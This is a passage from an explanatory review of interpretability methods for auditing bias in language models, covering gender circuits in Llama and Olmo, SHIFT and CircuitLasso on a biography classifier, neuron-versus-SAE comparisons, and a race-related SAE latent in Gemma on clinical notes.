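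Specificity is the most relevant measure for polysemantic units. It is a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose a head affects names, digits and web addresses equally. If the test includes all three, the head's specificity for names is one third. If the auditor doesn't think of web addresses, the score rises to one half, and with no controls it is a perfect 1. The score therefore depends on how well the auditor has guessed the head's other jobs, and a short list of controls can create false confidence in an audit.

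## Gender stereotypes and gender facts in Llama and Olmo

A language model that completes "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on the meaning of "sister", but if it completes "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", it relies on a stereotype. An auditor would like to remove the stereotype without affecting the fact. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested how far this is possible in two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They found that the circuits for the two behaviours overlap heavily, and that ablating the neurons behind stereotyped answers also damages factual ones.

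Vig and colleagues (2020) and Chintam and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of language models that produce gender bias using causal mediation analysis, a method closely related to activation patching. Veloso and Schütze object that work in this area tends to study a single task, such as predicting pronouns, or to treat all gendered answers alike. A component that researchers label as a source of bias in such a study may also let the model call a sister "she".

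### The GKnow prompts

GKnow is a benchmark of 91,490 English prompts, and Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of them. Each prompt has a subject that suggests a gender and an expected answer that depends on that gender. The subject can be a pronoun, a name, an explicit gender word such as "woman", a noun whose definition includes a gender, such as "sister", or a stereotyped occupation or trait. The answer can be any of these kinds except the one used for the subject.

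A prompt counts as stereotypical if its subject or answer is a stereotyped term, so "She is a nurse" is stereotypical. All other prompts count as factual. Veloso and Schütze classify names as factual, though they acknowledge that someone's gender can't always be guessed correctly from their name.

The circuit analysis covers only prompts that call for a pronoun ("The nurse is nice, isn't she") or a gender word ("The nurse identifies as female"). On the other prompts, both models gave the expected answer a very low probability.

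### Scoring edges with EAP-IG

Models of this size have more than a million edges between their components, so patching them one at a time would take too long. Veloso and Schütze estimated the effects with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It needs an original prompt and a corrupted one of the same length with a different answer, for example a prompt about a sister and the same prompt about a brother. The score for the edge from component u to component v is

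(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂zᵥ

The first factor is the difference between u's outputs on the corrupted and original prompts. The second factor is the average sensitivity of the model's loss L to v's input, measured at m points on a straight line from the corrupted prompt's word embeddings, z′, to the original's, z. Veloso and Schütze used five points. The product estimates how much the loss would change if only this edge carried the corrupted value.

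Averaging gradients over several points helps because, according to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), the gradient for a fully active neuron is close to zero even when the output depends on that neuron. For example, if the output rises in step with an input x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, and x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching changes the output by −1. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so an estimate from that point alone is also zero. At the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference of −2 gives −0.8, which is much closer to the actual change. Hanna and colleagues found that averaging produced more faithful circuits on many tasks, although full activation patching sometimes did better.

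Veloso and Schütze ranked the edges by score and kept the top 10,000, then the top 20,000, and so on. They stopped at the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. Even a circuit of 100,000 edges would contain less than 7% of all edges.

### Circuits that work on each other's prompts

To compare two circuits, Veloso and Schütze divided the number of edges (or components) in both by the number in at least one. When Llama had to answer with a gender word, the circuits for stereotyped terms and for nouns like "sister" had an overlap of 0.84 for components and 0.42 for edges. For pronoun answers, the figures were 0.66 and 0.46. Olmo's results were similar.

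Circuits for unrelated tasks also share many components, which makes a component overlap of 0.66 less remarkable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and the IOI task, in five models. The average component overlap between two tasks was 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The paper used different models from GKnow and built its circuits differently, so 0.56 is only an approximate baseline for GKnow, but a fairer one than zero.

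The edge overlap is stronger evidence. Two random sets, each with 7% of the edges, would have an overlap of only about 0.04. But circuits aren't random sets, and Veloso and Schütze compared gender tasks only with one another. Comparing these circuits with one for addition would have shown how much of the edge overlap is related to gender.

They also measured cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on one task that remains when only the circuit for another task is left intact. The table gives Llama's results for prompts that call for a gender word.

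| Circuit found with | Tested on pronouns | Tested on names | Tested on gendered nouns | Tested on stereotyped terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Names | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Gendered nouns | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Stereotyped terms | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The stereotype circuit reaches a faithfulness of 1.00 on factual prompts such as "She identifies as", compared with 0.91 for the circuit found using those prompts. Veloso and Schütze conclude from such results that stereotypical and factual gender are severely entangled.

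But the stereotype circuit transfers to pronouns better than the pronoun circuit transfers to stereotyped terms. In Llama, the pronoun circuit recovers only 42% of the performance on stereotyped terms. In Olmo, it recovers 62%, while the stereotype circuit again recovers 100% of the performance on pronouns. The stereotype circuit therefore seems to contain what the model needs for the easy factual prompts, along with much that those prompts don't require.

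Differences in circuit size could produce this pattern. In Llama, the stereotype and pronoun circuits have an edge overlap of only 0.08 despite perfect transfer. But even if a circuit of 10,000 edges lay entirely inside one of 100,000, the two would have an overlap of only 0.1. A large circuit may work on many other tasks because it includes so much of the model. An auditor can take a faithfulness of 1.00 as good evidence that the stereotype circuit is unsafe to delete, but it is only weak evidence that the model handles gender stereotypes and pronouns in the same way.

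### Ablating the stereotype neurons

Several earlier studies reported reducing bias by ablating individual neurons, so Veloso and Schütze tried this too. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and averaging the effect of each small change on the probability of the expected answer. They then ablated the neurons that mattered most for stereotyped subjects with gender-word answers, since someone trying to remove bias would choose those.

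The next table shows the effect of setting the top 50 neurons to zero. The neutral answer is "they" or "person". The three figures for each set of prompts add up to 100%, so they are shares of the probability the model gives to these answers.

| Model and prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | 67.7% → 47.0% | 28.9% → 23.8% | 3.4% → 29.2% |
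| Llama, factual | 91.5% → 79.9% | 7.2% → 12.4% | 1.3% → 7.8% |
| Olmo, stereotypical | 63.7% → 56.3% | 26.6% → 31.1% | 9.7% → 12.6% |
| Olmo, factual | 90.1% → 82.8% | 8.0% → 13.5% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

Ablating 50 random neurons in Llama had no significant effect, so the damage to factual answers depends on which neurons are ablated.

Most of the probability lost in the fall from 67.7% to 47.0% went to neutral answers, so the fall overstates the reduction in bias. Llama's average share for the stereotypical gender was 2.3 times the share for the opposite one before the ablation and still 2.0 times afterwards. On factual prompts, the same ratio fell from about 13 to about 6. The ablation therefore did little to stop Llama from preferring "female" to "male" for a nurse, and it did more harm to the model's ability to choose between the two for a sister.

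In Olmo, ablating the top ten neurons produced the whole reduction on stereotypical prompts. Ablating another 40 removed no more bias, leaving the expected share at 56.3%, but lowered the factual share further, from 85.5% to 82.8%.

The size of the drop also depends on the kind of ablation. When Veloso and Schütze replaced the activations with their averages, Llama's factual share fell by only 3.3 percentage points, while Olmo's fell by 32.5 points, more than twice its drop on stereotypical prompts. They note that both methods can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. The exact figures therefore don't reliably show how much gender knowledge the neurons hold, but the factual share fell in both models under both methods.

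Ablating just five neurons also damaged Olmo's grammar. Veloso and Schütze used prompts that call for a pronoun after a stereotyped subject and counted the parts of speech among the ten most likely next words. The ablation cut the number of personal pronouns from 308 to 130 and raised the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344.

### When damage counts as debiasing

An auditor who tested the ablated Llama only on prompts about nurses and plumbers would miss its errors about sisters. The ablation would look successful on such a test because the stereotypical answer has become less likely. A model that had lost all knowledge of gender would score even better, because "she" would be no more likely than "he" for anyone.

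StereoSet, a widely used bias benchmark, has this blind spot. Each item offers a stereotypical completion, an anti-stereotypical one and one that makes no sense in context. On the 104 items that Veloso and Schütze used, ablating 50 neurons in Olmo reduced the stereotypical completion's share from 65.6% to 61.4%, which on its own looks like a modest improvement. In Llama the change was too small to be statistically significant, so StereoSet showed little of either the apparent gain or the damage.

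*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) is a benchmark built to expose this problem. It contains neutral sentences, where a model shouldn't favour either gender, and sentences with gender cues, where it should favour the gender indicated. Its score combines the two, so a model can't do well by ignoring gender. After the ablation, Llama's gap between masculine and feminine answers shrank from 6.5 to 2.2 percentage points on neutral sentences, which is what a debiasing method should do. But it also shrank by about two thirds on sentences with cues, from 45.6 to 15.3 points. An audit of gender bias therefore needs to include factual gender among its control behaviours.

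### Why the circuits overlap

None of this shows that the neurons are polysemantic. The model may compute a single variable for whether the subject is female and use it to choose the answer. "Sister" and "nurse" would set that variable in different ways, but the later computation would be the same. The functions would then be entangled, as circle and spiral detection are when both depend on curve detectors, but each neuron would still represent only one thing.

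The equal shrinkage on DiFair fits this explanation, though the gap would also shrink if the ablated model gave less probability to gendered words in general. Another experiment also fits it. Veloso and Schütze ablated neurons in Llama that were important only for prompts with stereotyped subjects. Ablating 50 such neurons changed the share of the stereotypical answer only from 67.7% to 68.0%, so the neurons that looked specific to stereotypes contributed almost nothing to the stereotype.

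If the model uses one gender variable for both facts and stereotypes, finer units won't help, as in the earlier example of the model that scores job applicants. The auditor would need to find the connection that makes "nurse" count as female. If the same neurons hold one feature for factual gender and another for stereotypes, SAE latents might separate them.

An auditor can't distinguish these possibilities by ablating whole neurons. Instead, the auditor could record the shared neurons' activations for many pairs like "sister" and "brother" and compute the average difference, then do the same for pairs like "nurse" and "plumber". If the two differences point in the same direction, the neurons probably carry one variable. Clearly different directions would mean that the neurons carry distinct signals for gender facts and gender stereotypes, which the auditor could try to separate.

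The overlap may also come from the prompts' wording. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured a similar confound using sentence pairs that varied whether the target words matched and whether their meanings matched. In all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were more similar for one word with two meanings than for two words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Wording also affected SAEs, since 18–36% of the latents active for words with two meanings failed to distinguish those meanings.

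That experiment was about words like "bank", so it applies to GKnow only by analogy, but the analogy is close. The prompts "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" differ in one word and have the same answer. A neuron that helps the model finish a tag question would be important for both, even if it had nothing to do with gender.

EAP-IG partly protects against this because the original and corrupted prompts share a template. A component that responds only to the template has the same output on both prompts, so its edges score zero. The neuron scores lack this protection because they compare each neuron's activation with zero rather than with its activation on a second prompt.

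The neuron lists suggest that the concern is justified. When Llama's answer was a pronoun, 70 of the 100 most important neurons for stereotyped subjects were also in the top 100 for nouns like "sister". But for stereotyped subjects, the top 100 for pronoun answers and the top 100 for gender-word answers shared only 9 neurons, even though the stereotypes were the same. The overlap therefore depends far more on the kind of prompt and answer than on whether the gender comes from a stereotype or from the noun's meaning. This is also evidence against a single gender variable whose neurons matter equally for every kind of answer.

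Veloso and Schütze multiplied some of the shared neurons' output vectors by the model's vocabulary matrix to see which words each neuron promotes or suppresses. One neuron in Olmo promotes "her" and "she" and suppresses "he" and "his", so it clearly concerns gender. The three Llama neurons they list as common to all four pronoun tasks instead separate "he" from "him" or "his", which is a distinction of grammatical case. The tasks all call for a subject pronoun, and that is enough to explain why they share these neurons.

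At least some of the ablated neurons must carry gender information that the factual answers depend on, because the ablation halved the ratio between the shares of "she" and "he" on factual prompts. Ablating only template neurons, which raise all pronouns together, would have left that ratio unchanged.

The circuit results have a different weakness, because the search for the stereotype circuit compares stereotyped subjects with explicit gender words. The corrupted prompt replaces a term like "nurse" with "male", and a term like "plumber" with "woman". An edge that handles only explicit gender words can therefore carry different values on the two prompts and enter the stereotype circuit without playing any part in the stereotype. Replacing "nurse" with "plumber" would avoid this.

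An auditor who suspects that wording explains an overlap should repeat the search with different templates for the two functions before reporting polysemantic neurons, and should add controls such as "The table is nice, isn't it". Neurons that matter just as much for this control process the tag question rather than gender. The auditor should also check that the entanglement appears under more than one attribution method. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and a second method to the same task, the two circuits had a component overlap of only 0.23, which is lower than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

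### Removing the stereotype and keeping the fact

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to remove stereotypical gender from a model's representations while preserving factual gender. They used probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from activations. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) pursued the same goal for language modelling and translation.

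Methods that remove a direction from the activations can work even if no neuron is devoted to stereotypes, but the stereotype and the fact must have different directions. If those directions overlap, we have to choose between removing the stereotype completely and preserving the full factual signal. Suppose factual gender has the direction (1, 0) and stereotypical gender has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing the stereotype's direction completely turns the factual signal into (0.64, −0.48), so a later layer that reads factual gender along (1, 0) gets 0.64 instead of 1.

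The alternative is to remove only the part of the stereotype that is at right angles to the fact. This leaves the factual signal unchanged but turns the stereotype into (0.6, 0). Later layers then receive the same signal for a nurse as for someone the text has described as female, but at 60% of the usual strength. The closer the two directions are, the more of the stereotype survives, and if they coincide, the two can't be separated at that layer.

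## Removing gender from a biography classifier: neurons compared with SAE latents

A classifier that sorts biographies by profession has no legitimate use for gender, so an auditor can delete any gender information it relies on without having to preserve a related fact. This makes the task easier than GKnow's. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such a classifier to introduce SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), in which a person inspects the SAE latents behind the classifier's decisions and ablates those unrelated to the task. SHIFT worked much better than ablating neurons, although later work raises doubts about which neurons belong in such a comparison.

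### A classifier that reads gender

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. For training, Marks and colleagues kept only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Most methods for removing an unwanted signal need labelled examples in which the signal and the correct answer disagree. The training set has no such examples, and SHIFT does not use the balanced set.

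The classifier takes its input from Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 70 million parameters. It averages the residual stream at the second-to-last layer over the whole biography and takes a weighted sum of the result. Training adjusted only the weights in this sum, not the language model.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
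| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

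The first two columns also indicate which people each classifier gets wrong. An answer that is right about profession is also right about gender for male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, but wrong about gender for female professors and male nurses, who don't. If profession accuracy is P and gender accuracy is G, the average profession accuracy is P + G − 50 for the first two groups and P − G + 50 for the other two. The original classifier therefore averaged 99.3% on male professors and female nurses, and 24.5% on female professors and male nurses.

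### From the circuit to the ablation

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the SAE latents that matter most for the classifier's answers on the training data.
2. Inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents inside the language model.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

For the first step, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the neuron blocks and the residual stream at every layer. Each SAE has 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. It rewrites an activation x as

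x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the strength of latent i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. This error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Keeping it in the sum means that the model behaves exactly as before until someone changes one of the fᵢ.

The researchers then estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if each fᵢ were zero. They averaged gradients over ten points, much as EAP-IG does, summed each latent's effects over all positions in a biography, and then averaged these sums over biographies. The circuit consisted of the 67 latents whose scores exceeded a threshold.

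They interpreted each latent by looking at the passages of ordinary web text and books that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One latent was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to profession.

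Ablating those 55 latents raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%. Marks and colleagues checked their judgement by using the balanced data to find the 55 latents in the circuit that contributed most to gender accuracy. Ablating that set also gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%.

Retraining helps because the classifier's original weights were fitted with all the latents present. It is also risky because gender still predicts every label in the training data, so the classifier can learn to use any gender information that survives in the error term or in latents below the threshold. Gender accuracy fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%, so this doesn't seem to have happened here. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%, only 2.9 percentage points below the oracle.

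### Why the neurons did worse

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but stopped at the inspection step because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words in sentences containing capital letters or numbers. Another was positive on words starting with a capital letter and negative on many other words with no obvious theme. Since the names of people, universities and hospitals all start with capitals, such a neuron could carry information about gender, profession or both. An analyst therefore has no basis for deciding whether to ablate it.

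Other people also found the neurons hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues recruited machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate units for interpretability from 0 to 100. The 30 most important latents for the biography task averaged 81.5, and the 30 most important neurons averaged 36.0. A high rating means only that a unit's meaning seemed clear to the rater. The raters often described a unit's subject matter and overlooked its grammatical role, so they may have found some units clearer than they are.

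Since nobody could choose neurons by eye, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender, then ablated them. Even with this data, which SHIFT has to do without, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%, and gender accuracy was still 73.2%.

By the same arithmetic as before, the classifier was right about 98.7% of people who fit the training pattern and 52.3% of those who did not. So the main problem was that the ablation left too much gender information, rather than that it destroyed information about profession. Gender may have been spread over many more than 55 neurons. Marks and colleagues found something similar in how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

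Comparing equal numbers of neurons and latents therefore favours the latents. Ablating several hundred neurons might have removed more of the gender information, perhaps along with some information about profession. But equal numbers are reasonable when a person has to inspect every unit, because the number of units determines how much work the audit takes.

### What made the task easy

Marks and colleagues planted the bias, so they knew what it was. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, because the analyst only has to judge whether each latent is relevant to profession. But an analyst who expects a gender bias will recognise "née" as a clue more readily than one who doesn't. A stronger test would give the latents to analysts who knew the task but not the bias.

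The bias also affected every training example, so the latents behind it had large average effects and easily passed the threshold for inclusion in the circuit. If the classifier had used gender in only a few biographies, those latents' average effects could have fallen below the threshold, as a rarely active attention head's can.

Professors and nurses have distinctive vocabularies, which makes it easy to decide which latents are relevant. This may be harder with medical notes, to which other researchers have applied the same method. One person can also review all 67 latents in this circuit, but Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and a more complex judgement in a larger model could depend on far more latents.

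Finally, the tests did not measure whether the ablated language model could still refer to a sister as "she". A chatbot would need this ability, but a classifier doesn't because it never writes text.

### CircuitLasso and larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters. Marks and colleagues had already tried SHIFT on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Yin and colleagues also introduced a faster way to find the latents, called CircuitLasso. It averages each latent's strength over a biography and predicts profession from these averages by choosing weights A that minimise

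prediction loss + λ Σᵢ |Aᵢ|

The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at or near zero. In CircuitLasso, the analyst inspects the latents with the largest weights, sets the gender-related ones to zero and passes the rest directly to the classifier. SHIFT instead turns the remaining latents back into activations and adds the SAE's error term. CircuitLasso leaves that term out, which also discards any gender information in it.

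The Pythia-70M results aren't an independent replication. Yin and colleagues probably copied their figures for the original classifier and for SHIFT, which all match the 2024 figures to the decimal. The Gemma-2-9B results are new. The table below covers both Gemma models and includes concept bottleneck probing, a rival method that Marks and colleagues had also tested. In their version, the classifier's only input is how similar a biography is to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "dissertation".

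| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
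| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Retraining was optional in Pythia-70M but essential in the Gemma models. Without it, SHIFT raised profession accuracy in Gemma-2-2B by only 3.2 percentage points. Gender accuracy fell to 51.6%, so the classifier was no longer relying on gender, but it had also become worse at recognising the professions of people who fit the training pattern. Retraining on the same biased data raised profession accuracy to 94.2%. The information about profession must therefore have survived the ablation, even though the old weights could not use it well.

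The keyword method did almost as well in the larger model without an SAE, and its worst-group accuracy equalled that of retrained CircuitLasso. Someone who only wants a fair classifier might reasonably choose it. But an auditor also has to report what the original classifier was doing wrong, and can learn something about that from the latents for "he" and female names but not from the keywords.

CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select latents in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 seconds for SHIFT. These times exclude inspecting the latents, which would probably take longer. At two minutes per latent, inspecting the 71 that SHIFT selected would take more than two hours, so saving 13 minutes on selection matters little. It would matter more to an auditor who had to search for many behaviours.

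The penalty doesn't determine how to divide the weight between latents that carry the same information. Suppose one latent detects "she", another detects "her", and both have the same average strength in every biography. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions and penalties. If the method returns (1, 0), the analyst might see and ablate only the first latent, and a retrained classifier could switch to the second. With retraining, gender accuracy stayed between 50.5% and 52.8% in all three models, so the switch does not seem to have happened here. But checking this required the balanced data, which an auditor may not have.

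CircuitLasso can also trace connections between components, though the biography experiment used latents from a single layer. Yin and colleagues tested this ability on 16 small networks whose true circuits are known. On average, CircuitLasso found about 40% of the true connections, compared with 49% for EAP-IG. CircuitLasso also added slightly fewer false connections, which Yin and colleagues consider a more serious error in practice than missing true ones. For an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism, missing a connection is usually worse, because a false one can still be tested and rejected.

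### Which neurons?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated neurons by comparing SAEs with the wrong ones. A block of neurons in a transformer computes the neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a vector such as this result, whereas Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves.

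For example, suppose a block has two neurons. The first responds to female names with strength g and writes (1, 1) to the residual stream for each unit of activation. The second responds to medical words with strength m and writes (1, −1). The block's output is (g + m, g − m), so both coordinates respond to names and to medical words, and ablating either coordinate damages both signals. An analyst who looks at the neurons' activations instead finds that each neuron responds to only one of the two kinds of word.

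This is a case of rotated axes rather than superposition. Each neuron's nonlinear function acts only on that neuron's activation, which creates pressure during training for features to line up with neurons. The output coordinates have no such function, so features are under less pressure to line up with individual coordinates. Real blocks usually have several times more neurons than output coordinates, so some overlap in the output is unavoidable.

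Arora and colleagues tested the idea on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, adapting the tasks and code of the SHIFT study. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four constructions and evaluated the circuits on 40 more. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

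A different scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It replaces each nonlinear function with a linear one that gives the same output for the current input, then multiplies the resulting gradient by the change in activation. For example, Llama's nonlinear function is x·σ(x), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At x = −1.28, the function's value is about −0.28 but its slope is almost zero, so an estimate based on the ordinary gradient would miss its contribution. RelP treats σ(x) as fixed at 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 gives the correct −0.28. RelP also needs only one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the averaged gradients in this experiment.

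With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of it. This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour. The connections were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to read.

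They then examined how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

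The 23 neurons are good evidence that some individual neurons have understandable roles, but they make up only 9% of the circuit. An auditor can't ignore the other 234, because the bias may depend on them. Some labels are also imprecise. A neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

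### What would settle the dispute

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the SHIFT study, neurons did worse than SAE latents partly because ablating 55 neurons removed too little gender information. Much of that disadvantage may come from using output coordinates, and hidden neurons chosen with RelP could well have done better. But Marks and colleagues had already given up on interpreting the neurons before they measured how well ablation worked. A smaller circuit helps with inspection only if its neurons are also easier to understand.

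The neurons in a small circuit can also have other functions. The 200 neurons that control verb agreement may affect many other behaviours, which tests of verb agreement would not detect. The GKnow ablations showed that removing a small number of neurons can be imprecise.

Someone has to train an SAE for every part of the model under study, SAEs lose some of the information in the activations, and Arora and colleagues point out that SAE latents can be polysemantic too. An auditor would therefore have good reason to prefer neurons if they worked equally well.

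A direct test would repeat SHIFT on the same biographies with hidden neurons scored by RelP, in both Pythia-70M and Llama. It would ablate enough neurons to bring gender accuracy close to 50%, instead of stopping at 55 neurons, and then compare the effects on profession accuracy and on unrelated behaviours. Analysts who did not know about the gender bias would have to choose the neurons. If they succeeded, auditors would not need SAEs for this kind of bias. If they failed, but neurons chosen with balanced data worked as well as latents, the advantage of SAEs would be that latents are easier to interpret.

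## A race-related latent in clinical notes

In the biography experiment, an analyst could recognise latents for "she" or "née" and delete them, because gender had no bearing on the task and the bias was large. Removing bias is harder with hospital notes. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a latent in each of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, that responds both to the term "African-American" and to cocaine use. Strengthening this latent greatly changed how the models judged patients, but ablating it, along with several similar latents, did little to reduce racial bias in the models' answers about realistic cases.

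### Finding the latent with a probe

Ahsan and Wallace used discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay, from MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. They took one summary for each adult who identified as Black or white. They ran each summary through the model and then through an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the model's middle layer, and recorded each latent's highest activation in the summary. They trained a classifier to predict race from these values, with the same kind of penalty as CircuitLasso, so most latents received a weight of zero. They chose the latent with the largest weight as their candidate for a race-related latent.

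The latent alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. AUROC is the probability that the latent is more active on a random Black patient's summary than on a random white patient's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the latent seems to respond to more than explicit mentions of it.

That inference depends on how many of the patients were Black. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar sample from the same database, in which about 10% of patients were Black. If the share was also 10% here, and race appeared only in Black patients' summaries, then it appeared in 43% of them. A latent that fired only on those mentions would have an AUROC of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5, or just under 0.72. With equal numbers of Black and white patients, the same latent would reach only 0.54. The first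 case is extreme, but an analyst could rule it out by deleting all words for race and measuring the AUROC again.

The passages that activate the latent most are better evidence. Besides "Black" and "African-American", they mention preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure during pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. They also mention incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar mixture in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the pattern isn't unique to Gemma.

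### Three explanations for the mixture

The latent may be polysemantic. In that case, the SAE has merged a feature for Black identity with unrelated features for crime or drug use. The model itself might not connect these features, and a larger dictionary might separate them.

The latent may instead match a single feature, such as the model's estimate of how likely the patient is to be Black, which rises when a note mentions jail or cocaine. The label "Black patient" would then be correct, and the problem would be the model's stereotype. A larger dictionary wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with a single variable for gender.

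Third, the latent may track something that only correlates with race in the hospital's records. For example, it might respond to passages about a patient's background, where doctors record race, drug use and imprisonment close together. If such passages are more common in Black patients' notes, the probe would select this latent whether or not Gemma associates drug use and imprisonment with race.

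Medical records contain many such correlates. Adam and colleagues deleted words for race from nursing notes and trained simple models to predict it from what remained. Their best AUROC was 0.83 for the Boston hospital and 0.78 for one in New York. Words such as "sickle" and "asthma" predicted that a patient was Black, while "reddened" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was white, perhaps because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. In the Boston notes, the AUROC was still 0.73 without the 25 most predictive words for each race. When 42 physicians tried to guess race from ten of these notes, they were right only 54% of the time.

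The records can affect which latent the probe selects, but they can't explain why that latent fires on "cocaine". Its response depends only on the text and on weights fixed before the experiment. The text may still mislead an analyst, because a transformer's activations at one token can contain information from earlier tokens. A latent that is active at "cocaine" may be responding to "African-American" earlier in the same note. To rule this out, an auditor would need to test the latent on sentences about cocaine that don't mention race.

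### Steering towards a race

Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether the latent affects what the models write. They gave each model 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked for the patient's race, a yes or no on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and the reasoning behind the answer. To steer the model, they raised the latent's activation from z to

z + α·z_max

where z_max is the highest activation of any latent on that input. The steering factor α was 0.03 for the 2B model and 0.06 for the 9B model. They then converted the latents back into activations and let the later layers continue.

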